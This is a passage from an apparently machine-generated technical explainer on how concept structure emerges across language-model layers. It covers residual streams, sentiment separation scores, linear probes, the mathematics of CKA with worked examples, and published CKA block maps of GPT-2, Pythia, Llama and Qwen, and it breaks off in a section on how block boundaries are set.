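# How concept structure forms across the layers of language models: gradual build-up, sudden transitions and what CKA similarity shows

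## What does it mean for concept structure to emerge across layers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which make the prediction in a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer produces a numerical representation of the text, which researchers can record. Texts that share a concept, such as positive sentiment, often have representations that are grouped together and separate from those of other texts. For many concepts, this grouping is weak in the early layers, clear in the middle layers and less clear in the last layers. Concept structure emerges across layers in the sense that this grouping appears as the text passes through the stack.

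Researchers were studying such recordings before transformers dominated the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a period between 2016 and 2019 when researchers trained small classifiers on one layer after another and catalogued the many properties they could extract. Much of that work aimed to find where in a network a property becomes readable. Determining whether it becomes readable gradually or within one or two layers is a separate problem, which requires a measure of structure and a definition of "sudden". Some measures track a single concept, while others, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), score the overall similarity of two layers' representations.

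### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. This starting vector is called the embedding, and the model's layers then update it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for the vector that each token carries through the layers.

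Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: in "the film was long but I loved it", attention can bring information about "film" and "loved" into the vector for "it". In models of the GPT type a token can receive information only from itself and from earlier tokens. The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately, as the account of the architecture in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) makes clear. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for a whole layer

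x(l+1) = x(l) + update(l)

where x(l) is the token's vector on entering layer l and the update is the sum of what the two blocks add. Applied from the first layer to the last, the rule makes the final vector equal to the embedding plus every update along the way, a sum that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes out in full. One consequence, which Elhage and colleagues stress, is that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

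A few recent models modify the plain running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that carries several parallel streams for each token and mixes them at every layer before adding the layer's output, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a similar design with four streams. The mixing weights form a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one, which stops mixing from amplifying the streams. A token in such a model has several vectors per layer, so anyone measuring change across depth has to choose which stream or combination of streams to record.

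### Activations as points in space

The numbers in the residual stream at a given layer are called activations. A small model has hundreds of them per token, and a large one can have tens of thousands. A token's activations at one layer form a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. With one vector per text, a thousand texts give a cloud of a thousand points at every layer.

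Concept structure is the arrangement of points in the cloud: which points form groups, and the direction and distance from one group to another. Single coordinates seldom matter because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with the weight matrices that act on it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore prefer quantities that a rotation doesn't change, such as distances and angles. Many also work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level properties as directions in this space.

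### Sentiment at one layer, then at every layer

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". They filled the gaps with either two positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated). If we run these reviews through a model and record the residual stream at the adjective at one layer, we get a group of points for the positive reviews and another for the negative ones.

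Averaging each group gives two central points, and the line from the negative centre to the positive one is the concept direction for sentiment at that layer. Any new text's position along this line indicates its sentiment.

The length of the line means little alone, because the scale of activations differs from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides it by the spread within the groups:

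separation = distance between the two averages ÷ √(mean of the two groups' total variances)

The denominator is roughly the distance of a typical text from the centre of its own group. If the centres lie 6 units apart and a typical text lies 12 units from its centre, separation is 0.5. Whether the groups overlap at that score depends on how their spread is distributed across dimensions. They would overlap if the spread were concentrated along the concept direction, but if it were shared evenly among 2,048 dimensions, each group would extend only about 0.27 units in that direction, and the gap of 6 would be more than twenty times as wide. Henry therefore treats separation as a convenient proxy and warns that two layers with equal scores can differ in how well a classifier could tell the groups apart.

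A linear probe tests that more directly. This simple classifier, often logistic regression, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some of the texts and measures accuracy on the others. The probe's direction can closely match the difference of averages. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 99.1% between the two, against 0.5% for a random direction. The two methods' curves across layers can still differ, because a probe's accuracy cannot exceed 100% while separation can keep growing.

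Neither number shows that the model uses the direction, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about what the presence of information proves. There is better evidence that models use a direction for sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews.

Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of scores. Henry's separation curve for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B, computed from 250 pairs of texts, peaks at layer 10 of 24, a relative depth of 42%. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on every layer of three Llama models and reached about 90% accuracy on film reviews in the middle layers. The direction has to be computed separately at each layer because it changes between layers. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution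 Maps* (2026), reports that the direction rotates substantially while a concept is forming and is steadier afterwards.

The separation curve also depends on which token and which texts are used. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at commas as well as on emotional words, and commas accounted for nearly half of the loss in their erasure experiment. Di Palma and colleagues compared six ways of condensing a text into one vector and found that the usual choice, the last token, was not consistently the best. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 221 events, each written in positive and negative versions, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, one sentiment direction held up well across all these versions, but it captured only 17 to 30% of the squared difference between the representations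 of a positive text and its negative counterpart. A separation curve follows the part of the difference that the texts share, and the rest may develop at other layers.

The logit lens gives another kind of curve. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the later layers added nothing, to get the next token the model would predict from that layer.

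### Gradual and sudden as measurements

A model has a finite number of layers, so any measure tracked across depth changes in steps, and a step can be called sudden only relative to the others. If a separation score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 24 layers and every layer contributes equally, each adds about 0.03, and 80% of the rise takes about 20 layers. If instead one layer adds 0.6 and the other 23 share the remaining 0.2, that one layer accounts for three quarters of the rise, and its step is about seventy times the average of the others.

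That example combines two tests: how many layers hold most of the change, and how large the biggest step is compared with the typical step. A change can pass one and fail the other. If a score in a 24-layer model climbs evenly over five neighbouring layers and is flat elsewhere, the change is concentrated in about a fifth of the layers, but no layer stands out from its neighbours. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes this sort of rise, reporting that probing accuracy for places and dates improves "drastically but smoothly" in the early and middle layers. In an 80-layer model, one step can be ten times the size of each of the others and still make up only about a ninth of the total change. Layer counts should be given with relative depth because the number of layers in the model also matters. A change that occupies 5% of the depth takes about one layer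 out of 24 but four out of 80.

The third test is whether the step survives a change of measure, prompts and tokens. Two cases from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show why this test is needed. When they compared activation statistics between the layers of Pythia 12B, they found an abrupt break at layer 4. Two coordinates with enormous variance, which first appear at that layer, caused the break, and without them the comparison showed smooth drift. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's activations, recovered sensible predictions from earlier layers. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the prediction first appears at layer 21, but that is only where it takes a format that the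 output matrix can decode.

Measures can also hide jumps. If sentiment becomes readable abruptly in each text, but at layer 8 in one and layer 14 in another, the average over many texts rises smoothly. Lad and colleagues list this kind of averaging over tokens as a limitation of their study. Smoothing has a similar effect. Henry's measure of how fast separation changes uses a moving average over three layers, which turns a one-layer jump of 0.6 into three steps of 0.2. The choice of token can also change the shape of a curve. When Du and colleagues averaged over all tokens, traces of tone and audience grew clearer towards the later layers, but with only the last token, the traces were already clear in the early to middle layers and the curve was flatter after that.

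### Why additive updates favour gradual change

Each layer adds its update to the stream, so x(l+1) starts as a copy of x(l). An update that is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by only about 11 degrees. Updates also tend to shrink relative to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains that before training, every block's output has the same expected size because the block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream keeps growing. If all updates had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the next update would be about a third as long as the stream after 10 layers and about a ninth after 80. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with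 Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the stream's growth is why deep layers contribute so little.

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring layers, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. But removing the first layer ruined the output. Such results support the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer moves the prediction slightly closer to its final form.

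A particular concept can still jump at a single layer. The gap between the average for positive texts and the average for negative texts changes at each layer by the difference between the two groups' average updates. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the gap has length 2. An update of length 10 barely moves the stream, but if it pushes the two groups 4 units further apart, the gap triples in one layer. A measure of sentiment would then jump at that layer even though a measure of the whole stream would barely change.

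The behaviour of the layers can also change abruptly. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of each layer's update to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model. At the same point, the updates switch from mostly opposing what is already in the stream, which suggests erasure, to mostly reinforcing it. They call this a phase transition. The measurement used only ten mathematics problems, though they repeated their main analyses on other Llama and Qwen models. It describes how layers change the stream in general, not when any particular concept appears.

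### Change across depth and change over training

"Emergence" and "phase transition" have a second, probably more common use, which is to describe changes during training. A model's weights change over many thousands of training steps, and researchers who save copies along the way can plot an ability against training time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines a phase transition broadly, as any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest, and applies the term to attention heads that appear during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the average length of the correct words in a small model's output rose steeply during training, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The survey by Barez and colleagues also treats phase transitions as part of learning dynamics. Lad and colleagues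 and Csordás and colleagues instead use the same words for a change between one layer and the next in a finished model, whose weights stay fixed while it processes a text.

An ability can appear within a short stretch of training yet build up gradually over twenty layers in the finished model. The reverse is also possible, so a sudden change during training is not evidence of a sudden change across layers, or vice versa.

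Changes across layers and changes during training are related in some ways. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. In five language models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers. Untrained models have no such peak, so it is a product of training. Belrose and colleagues found that the examples a model needs many training steps to learn also tend to be the ones it classifies only in its later layers.

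## How does CKA compare two layers, and what would a sudden change look like in it?

CKA scores how similarly two layers arrange the same texts, from 0 to 1. It needs no labels, unlike a separation curve, which follows one concept that the researcher has to choose and label in advance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural network layers. A sharp fall in the score from one layer to the next is a common sign of a sudden transition, but a concept can appear abruptly without causing such a fall.

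### Building the score

Suppose we run n examples through a model, where each example is either a single token or a whole text represented by one vector. The vectors from one layer form a matrix X, with a row for each example and a column for each activation. The vectors from another layer, for the same examples in the same order, form a matrix Y.

First we centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, which moves the middle of each cloud of points to the origin. Then we compute each layer's Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of examples:

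K = XX′ and L = YY′

Here X′ is X with rows and columns swapped. An entry of K is large and positive when two examples lie far from the centre in the same direction, negative when they lie on opposite sides, and zero when their directions are at right angles. Both tables are n by n, so we can compare them entry by entry even if the layers differ in width.

The comparison uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are statistically independent. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains it as a dot product: write each table out as one long vector, multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is high when the pairs of examples with large entries in one table also have large entries in the other. It also grows with the scale of the activations,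 so CKA divides the scale out:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two long vectors. For plain inner products, the same number comes from a shorter formula, known as linear CKA:

CKA = ‖Y′X‖² ÷ (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of Y′X is proportional to the covariance between one activation at one layer and one at the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances over all pairs. This sum can't be negative, so the score runs from 0 to 1, even though a cosine can in general reach −1. A score of 1 means the two Gram matrices are identical up to scale.

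Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, show why centring matters. They put some points at (−1, 0) with one label and the rest at (1, 0) with the other, add 1 to every inner product, and measure how well the resulting table matches the labels. The centred score is 1 whatever the proportions of the two groups, but the uncentred score varies with them and is 0.71 when the groups are equal in size. The effect could be larger in a language model. If the activation vectors at each of the two layers shared a component of length 100 and differed by only a few units, every inner product would be close to 10,000, and the uncentred score would be near 1 however the differences were arranged.

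Other measures of similarity, called kernels, can replace the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF):

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²)

The RBF kernel gives two examples a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. Centring the activations is no longer enough with this kernel, so we centre the table of similarities itself, and HSIC becomes tr(KHLH) ÷ (n − 1)². Here K and L are the two layers' tables, n is the number of examples, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. The bandwidth σ sets how local the comparison is, and Kornblith and colleagues chose it as a fraction of the median distance between examples. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), results with a fraction of 0.4 tracked linear CKA closely,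 while those with 0.2 differed much more. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that values on the same data also change with the kernel, the HSIC estimator, and whether similarity is expressed as a score or an angle. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same variant.

### Four points at three layers

Consider two positive and two negative texts in a model with only two activations per layer. At the first layer the positive texts are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative texts at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The next layer moves the four points to (±√5, ±√5), and the one after that to (±1, ±3), with every sign unchanged. The clouds are already centred. The inner products of the first text with all four texts are:

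| Layer | Points | With itself | With the other positive text | With the nearer negative text | With the opposite negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (±3, ±1) | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| 2 | (±√5, ±√5) | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | (±1, ±3) | 10 | −8 | 8 | −10 |

The other rows of each Gram matrix contain the same four numbers in a different order, so one row is enough to compute the score. For layers 1 and 2, the score is 200 ÷ √(328 × 200) = 0.78, and it is the same for layers 2 and 3. For layers 1 and 3, it is (100 − 64 − 64 + 100) ÷ 328 = 0.22.

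Two fairly similar steps thus lead to a very different arrangement. But at every layer, the first coordinate is positive for both positive texts and negative for both negative ones, so a linear probe would classify all four correctly. The 0.22 therefore doesn't show that the model had lost the concept.

The distance between the two groups' averages shrinks from 6 to 4.5 to 2 while the spread within each group grows from 1 to 2.2 to 3, so separation, the ratio of the two, falls from 6 to 2 to 0.67. Sentiment's share of the variance falls from 90% at layer 1 to 10% at layer 3, and the CKA scores reflect this drop.

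### What CKA ignores, and why it replaced CCA

Rotating or reflecting a layer's cloud of activations, or multiplying them all by one number, doesn't change linear CKA. Rotation and reflection leave the inner products unchanged, and the multiplier cancels in the division. The same holds for the RBF version if the bandwidth is set as a fraction of the median distance. Henry found that a concept's direction rotates while the concept is forming. If the whole cloud rotated with that direction, CKA would stay at 1.

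Stretching a single direction does change the CKA score. In the four-point example, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 multiplies the first coordinate by 0.75 and the second by 2.24, and this alone lowers CKA to 0.78. Such stretching doesn't affect an older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions at two layers along which the examples' positions correlate best. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that CCA treats two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation maps one onto the other. Under CCA, all three layers of the example would score 1 with each other.

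Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives every comparison the same score when a layer has at least as many activations as there are examples. With that many dimensions, a linear transformation can map almost any set of n points onto any other. Comparing layers with 4,096 activations on 1,000 texts would run into this problem. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the variance along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights have similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent, the standard training method, learns along these directions first.

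They then tested the measures on ten copies of a small image-recognition network, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA variant.

The same test on transformers gave CKA much less of an advantage. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models, each with an encoder of 12 sublayers that alternate between attention and MLP. They compared the encoders on 75,804 tokens and recorded activations at four points in each sublayer. The percentages of correct matches were:

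| Where the activations come from | Linear CKA | RBF CKA (0.4) | CCA (mean squared correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After normalisation | 78.6 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| After rescaling each coordinate | 95.6 | 96.5 | 87.8 |
| Output of attention or MLP | 86.0 | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| After adding the output to the residual stream | 73.6 | 98.1 | 95.2 |

In the residual stream, linear CKA did worst of the three. There were far more tokens than activations in this test, so CCA's problem with wide layers didn't arise. The case for linear CKA in language models therefore rests more on the argument about width and the results for image networks than on this test.

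The experiment also showed that a CKA pattern can depend on where in the sublayer the activations come from. Outputs of the same type of sublayer, attention or MLP, were more similar to one another than to outputs of the other type, which gave the grid of scores a checkerboard pattern. CKA also showed a checkerboard after the rescaling step. CCA could not, because rescaling single coordinates doesn't affect it, as its identical scores in the first two rows of the table confirm. If we plotted the similarity between each sublayer's output and the next sublayer's, the curve would be low at every step even if the residual stream were changing smoothly. A search for sudden transitions should therefore record activations at the same point in every layer.

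### Why high-variance directions decide the score

Principal components are uncorrelated patterns that together make up a cloud of points, in order of the variance they explain. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of them:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² ÷ (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here uᵢ lists the examples' relative positions along the i-th component at one layer, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is the variance that component explains. vⱼ and μⱼ are the same quantities at the other layer. The score is a sum of squared overlaps between components, each weighted by the product of the two variances. In the four-point example, both components are the same at all three layers and only their variances change, from 9 and 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 and 9. For the first two layers, the formula gives (9 × 5 + 1 × 5) ÷ (√82 × √50) = 0.78, as before.

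Because of the weighting, small components barely affect CKA. Suppose two layers share a component with 90% of the variance, and the remaining 10% in each layer is a single component unrelated to the other layer's. CKA is then 0.81 ÷ 0.82, or 0.99, although a tenth of the variance has completely changed. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) note in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that as the first component's share of the variance approaches 100%, CKA becomes the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. A few unusual examples can be enough to create such a dominant component.

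CKA can therefore stay high when readable information disappears. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance components significantly reduced probing accuracy but hardly affected CKA. The paper also proves that CKA can fall greatly when one class moves parallel to the boundary between two classes, even though the same boundary still separates them by the same margin. For example, if we move the two positive texts at layer 3 of the four-point example a very long way up from (1, ±3), they stay on the same side of the vertical line between the classes and at the same distance from it, but CKA between the original and altered layers falls towards 0.11.

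Variance and readability are related, however. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved that linear CKA is an average over reading tasks. Each task assigns a random target number to every example and finds, for each layer, the linear readout that best matches the targets under a penalty on large weights. The CKA score is the agreement between the two layers' readouts, averaged over many sets of random targets and normalised. The penalty favours high-variance directions because small weights are enough to read them. In the example, reading sentiment at layer 3 takes a weight three times as large as at layer 1. CKA therefore depends on how easily all possible properties can be read on average, so it reveals little about any one concept.

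CKA and probes sometimes agree. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of probes, which are classifiers trained on each layer, stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

A low score doesn't prove that the computation is different either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can support the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), such measures were never meant to show that two systems share a mechanism.

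### CKA after a residual update

If S is the centred sum of all updates to the residual stream between layers i and j, then Xⱼ = Xᵢ + S, and the Gram matrix becomes

Kⱼ = XᵢXᵢ′ + XᵢS′ + SXᵢ′ + SS′ = Kᵢ + E

where E collects the last three terms. CKA is the cosine of the angle between Kᵢ and Kᵢ + E, treated as long vectors. The part of E that is proportional to Kᵢ changes only the length, so the rest of E must do all the turning. If the norm of E is at most a fraction ε of the norm of Kᵢ, with ε below 1, the angle can't exceed arcsin ε, and therefore

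CKA ≥ √(1 − ε²)

A 10% change in the Gram matrix leaves the CKA score at 0.995 or higher, and a 30% change leaves it at 0.95 or higher. For a small relative change ε, the score falls by at most about ε²/2, so halving the change cuts the maximum drop to a quarter.

How much an update changes the Gram matrix depends on the update's direction. Suppose the centred activations at layer i all lie along one direction and the update is a fifth of their size. If the update shifts the texts along that same direction, in a pattern unrelated to their current positions, CKA falls to 0.96. If it adds the same pattern along an unused direction, the two middle terms of E vanish and CKA is 0.999. If that pattern separates the texts by a new concept, a probe could go from chance to perfect accuracy in one layer while CKA fell by a thousandth.

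High CKA scores between neighbouring layers are weak evidence that concepts build up gradually, because residual connections tend to produce such scores anyway. Residual connections don't guarantee high scores, though, because centring removes whatever all the texts have in common, which can be most of the residual stream. If vectors of length 100 differ from their mean by only 20, an update of length 10 that varies from text to text is a tenth of the vector's length but half of its distance from the mean. An update that is identical for every text has no effect on CKA, however large it is.

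### How small steps add up

Drops in CKA from one layer to the next don't simply add up. In the four-point example, 1 − CKA is 0.22 between layers 1 and 2 and again between layers 2 and 3, but 0.78 between layers 1 and 3. This means 1 − CKA isn't a true distance, since a true distance between layers 1 and 3 could be at most the sum of the two steps, 0.44.

The angle arccos(CKA) behaves like a distance. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) use it to treat a network's layers as points along a path on a sphere. In the example, each of the two steps covers 38.7 degrees, and the ends are 77.3 degrees apart. The steps add up to the distance between the ends, to within rounding, because the path is straight. On a winding path, where later layers partly undo earlier changes, they would add up to more.

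CKA is never negative, so no two layers can be more than 90 degrees apart. An 80-layer model that moved 3 degrees between each pair of neighbouring layers would cover 237 degrees in total, so its path could not be straight. The scores of neighbouring layers don't determine how similar its first and last layers are, so distant pairs have to be measured too.

### Reading a map, a curve and a transition score

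A CKA map is a grid of the scores between every pair of layers, usually coloured so that higher scores are brighter. The diagonal compares each layer with itself and is always 1. The cells next to the diagonal compare adjacent layers, and plotting their scores against depth gives the adjacent-layer curve. A bright square on the diagonal shows a run of layers that are all similar to one another. Researchers call such a run a block, which is different from the attention and MLP blocks inside a layer.

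Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use the whole map to find boundaries. Their transition score is the distance between neighbouring rows:

transition(l) = √ Σₖ (CKA(l + 1, k) − CKA(l, k))²

where k runs over all layers. It is high when layers l and l + 1 differ in how similar they are to the rest of the model. Goel and colleagues interpret large peaks as boundaries between compartments, and apply the score to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in order to choose layers that aren't redundant.

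Two hypothetical 24-layer models show how the three tools differ. In both, the layers follow a straight path of 69 degrees. The first model moves 3 degrees at every step. The second moves 58 degrees between layers 12 and 13 and half a degree at each of the other 22 steps.

| | Steady drift | Sudden step |
|---|---|---|
| CKA map | A bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance | Two bright squares, with dimmer rectangles where they are compared |
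| Adjacent-layer CKA | 0.999 everywhere | 0.53 between layers 12 and 13, above 0.9999 elsewhere |
| CKA of first and last layers | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Transition score | 0.09 in the middle, rising to 0.15 at the ends | 2.5 between layers 12 and 13, about 0.03 elsewhere |

Comparing only the first and last layers would not distinguish these models. The drifting model's adjacent-layer curve also doesn't show that its first and last layers differ so much.

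On the map, a steady drift can look a little like blocks because the cosine hardly falls at small angles. In the drifting model, layers eight apart still score 0.91. But each row of that model's map is brightest at its own layer and fades on both sides, so the bright part moves along by one layer from each row to the next. In the model with a step, the first 12 rows all darken at the same place, between layers 12 and 13.

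Even under steady drift, the transition score is higher at the first and last layers, because they are far from more of the model and the cosine changes more per degree at larger angles. A modest rise near the input or output is therefore not evidence of a boundary. The score also sums differences over all layers, so the same step produces a higher peak in a deeper model unless we divide by the square root of the number of layers.

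A single unusual layer can look like two transitions. If layer 15 differs from the rest but layers 14 and 16 are similar, the adjacent-layer curve dips twice and the transition score has two peaks. On the map, layer 15 appears as a dark stripe across an otherwise bright block. The CKA score between layers 14 and 16 shows whether the model has moved to a new arrangement or returned to the old one.

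Real models can resemble either of these patterns. Two examples are masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the CKA map of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA has a strong diagonal, with nearby layers more similar than distant ones, as a drift would produce. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a clear step in a 12-layer model. CKA is 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, drops to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and is close to 1 between adjacent layers after that. The step was in the same place at all five stages of the filling-in process that the study examined.

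How large that step looks depends on the scale. Measured as 1 − CKA, it is 0.838, more than 13 times the 0.062 of the step before. Measured as an angle, it is 81 degrees, about 4 times the previous step's 20 degrees. For small angles, 1 − CKA grows with the square of the angle, which exaggerates the contrast between large and small steps. Angles are therefore safer for judging whether one step stands out.

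## What do CKA maps of language models show?

CKA maps of language models usually contain blocks, which are runs of neighbouring layers that arrange the same texts in similar ways. Researchers disagree on how many blocks there are. One team found a single large block with only the first and last layers outside it, while another divides the layers into four stages. The teams studied different models, recorded different activations and used different rules to decide where a block ends.

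### Four stages in GPT-2 and Pythia

The widest set of maps comes from Lad and colleagues, who compared layer outputs in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. They used passages of up to 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and compared outputs only at the last token of each passage. For each batch of 128 passages, they computed an unbiased form of CKA, which corrects for the ordinary score's tendency to be too high when there are few examples. They describe the maps of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) as block-like and report similar patterns in the other models.

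They treat the blocks as evidence that models process text in stages, and propose four:

| Stage | Approximate position | What the layers seem to do | Evidence besides CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join fragments into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens, and changes to the first layer ruin the output |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning improve |
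| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply |

In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last fragment, as detokenization would require. Neurons that promote particular tokens start to appear around the midpoint in all the models and are most common about 85% of the way through the layers.

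Lad and colleagues identified these four stages by combining CKA maps with the evidence in the last column. The maps alone would not be enough, since they can't show what any layer does. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and note that several stages can overlap within one layer.

### Other counts, at other depths

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports three blocks, called feature extraction, compression and specialisation. The study tested GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. It used RBF CKA with a bandwidth equal to the median distance between examples. This bandwidth is wide enough that the scores are close to linear CKA, so the kernel is probably not why its number of blocks differs.

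The recording point is a more likely reason. Fu and colleagues took activations after normalisation and before the residual connection, not from the residual stream. In the translation models of Kornblith and colleagues, moving the recording point within a layer changed the pattern in the map.

The name "compression" comes from a separate analysis. Fu and colleagues estimated the linear transformation that best turns one layer's activations into the next layer's, then counted the directions in which it has a substantial effect. This count, the effective rank, falls in the middle layers of the three models that predict the next token. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions and fills in hidden words, keeps a high effective rank throughout, so not all transformers have a compression phase.

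Two recent models of similar depth also have different CKA maps. Goel and colleagues found two large blocks in the middle of Qwen3-4B (36 layers), with further transitions around them. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), CKA was similar throughout except at the first and last layers.

However, we can learn little from these maps about how the models arrange texts. Goel and colleagues ran 200 conversations through each model and kept the 30% of tokens where the model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. They cut the remaining sequences into stretches of 32 tokens and averaged all the tokens at the same position in each stretch. This left only 32 points per layer, each an average over many unrelated words. Most of what distinguishes one text from another, including its concepts, would cancel out in these averages.

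*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) applies CKA to vocabulary directions instead of activations. The directions come from the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Each token in the vocabulary gets a direction at every layer, and moving the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token. The examples in the Gram matrix are therefore vocabulary tokens. A block is a run of layers in which the directions for "black" and "white", for example, have a similar relation to each other and to the rest of the vocabulary.

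Gong and colleagues use CKA and four other diagnostics to locate a band of middle layers with stable geometry. Llama-3.1-8B completes its first transition by about layer 4 of 32 (13% depth), and Llama-3.3-70B reaches a stable intermediate geometry around layer 34 of 80 (43%). The 8B figure marks the end of the first transition and the 70B figure marks the start of the stable middle layers, so they don't show that larger models stabilize later.

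The band is useful for reading concepts. Gong and colleagues chose the band before testing, then searched it for concepts that a prompt implied but never named, such as "black hole" in a prompt about the boundary around an object that traps light. With the better of two lenses, the right concept ranked among the top ten candidates in at least one layer of the band for 54.5% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models. They didn't search outside the band, so this test can't show that concepts are harder to read elsewhere.

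### Who sets the boundaries?

A threshold makes a boundary reproducible, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. Lee and colleagues recorded activations at 11 sites in every layer, from the normalised input of the attention block to the output of the MLP, which gives 352 sites in a 32-layer model. They then calculated linear CKA between every pair of sites, using all the tokens in their texts.

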